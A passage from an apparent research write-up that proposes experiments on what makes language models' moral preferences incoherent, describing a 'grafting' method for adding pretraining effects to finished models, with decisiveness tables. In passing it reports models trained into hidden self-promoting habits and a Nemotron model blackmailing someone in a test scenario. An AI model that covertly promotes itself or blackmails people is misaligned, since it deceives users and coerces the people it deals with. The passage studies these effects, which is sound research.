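Researchers could also test pretraining by keeping the raters fixed and varying how much the writers of the pretraining documents disagree. In one collection of documents, all the writers would take the same side on a moral question. In another, formal writers would approve and casual writers would disapprove. If a model trained on the second collection answers formal and casual prompts differently, and a model trained on the first does not, then disagreement among writers can cause prompt dependence.

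Pretraining a large model twice is so expensive that Itzhak and colleagues called it unrealistic. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, describe a cheaper method called *grafting*. They train the base model on synthetic documents, record how much each of its parameters changes, and add those changes to the finished model:

$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

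Here θ stands for a model's parameters and Δ for the changes the documents cause. The second form shows that the method starts with the base model, adds the effect of the documents, then adds the effect of the original post-training without repeating that training.

The obvious alternative is to train the finished model on the documents directly, but this does more damage. In one set of experiments, the documents gave Qwen3 14B hidden habits such as promoting itself. After direct training, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% after grafting and 1% before either. Nutter and colleagues also measured how firmly the models preferred one outcome to another, using

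$$\text{decisiveness} = \text{average of } |2P(x \text{ over } y) - 1|$$

where P is the probability from a fitted Thurstonian model. If the fitted model always gives one option a 90% chance, decisiveness is 80%.

| Model | Before training | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 65.3% | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8% | 41.6% | 73.3% |

Decisiveness alone can't show the loss of coherence they describe, because a model that is truly indifferent between many outcomes will also have a low score. The fitted utilities can't reveal contradictions either, because they can't contain a cycle. A study of incoherent values would have to count contradictions directly.

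Since grafting itself lowered decisiveness in both models, the right comparison is between two grafted models, one using documents that agree and the other using documents that conflict. The OLMo 3 32B models would suit this test. Nutter and colleagues trained OLMo on documents at several stages of its development and grafted the resulting changes onto later versions. In the final Instruct model, changes learned before post-training left decisiveness slightly above its original 61.3%, while changes learned at later stages reduced it to between 31.9% and 44.2%.

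Grafting shows what effect a text could have, but it can exaggerate how much of that effect would survive normal training. Nutter and colleagues tested a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained on documents about good values before post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model blackmailed someone 31.5% of the time in a scenario that gave it the chance, compared with 37% for a model not trained on the documents. When Nutter and colleagues grafted the effect of the documents onto the fine-tuned model, the rate was only 1.2%, which suggests that ordinary post-training had erased most of the effect.

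Some effects of pretraining text survive later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models behaved better if their pretraining data included extra text that portrayed AI positively, and that the benefit remained after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) addresses the worry that later training will wash out a value learned from documents, as happened to compassion for animals in the experiments by Seawell and colleagues. A smaller model should therefore also go through the full procedure with the conflicting documents, followed by training on each of the four sets of verdicts. This would also test whether training on verdicts from raters who agree can remove a contradiction that the documents introduced.

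### What each result would mean

| Result | Cause that gains | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Many-rater models contradict themselves more than both single-rater models and models trained on flips | Rater disagreement | Raters understood the instructions differently but have similar values |
| Many-rater models and models trained on flips do equally badly, and worse than single-rater models | Rater noise | Conflicting verdicts weakened the training and left more of the starting model's habits in place |
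| Majority models have the firmest cycles | Rater disagreement, through voting | Clearer verdicts make all preferences firmer, so existing cycles become easier to detect |
| All four sets give the same result, and every model is less coherent than the starting model | Shared rater bias | Fine-tuning did the damage regardless of the verdicts |
| All four sets give the same result, but the two base models differ | Pretraining | The base models differ in size or design |
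| All four sets give the same result, but the contradictions disappear with another instrument | Instrument | Training made the model sensitive to the original format |
| Conflicting documents cause more contradictions than documents that agree | Pretraining | Grafting preserved an effect that normal post-training would remove |

No difference between the four sets would be the hardest result to interpret. Ten thousand verdicts may be too few to change a model's values much, since Liu and colleagues used nearly 15,000 for summaries alone, and Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference between reward models built on Gemma and Llama. The result would count against the rater explanation only if the same training procedure, with the same number of verdicts from simulated raters who disagreed, had already produced cycles.
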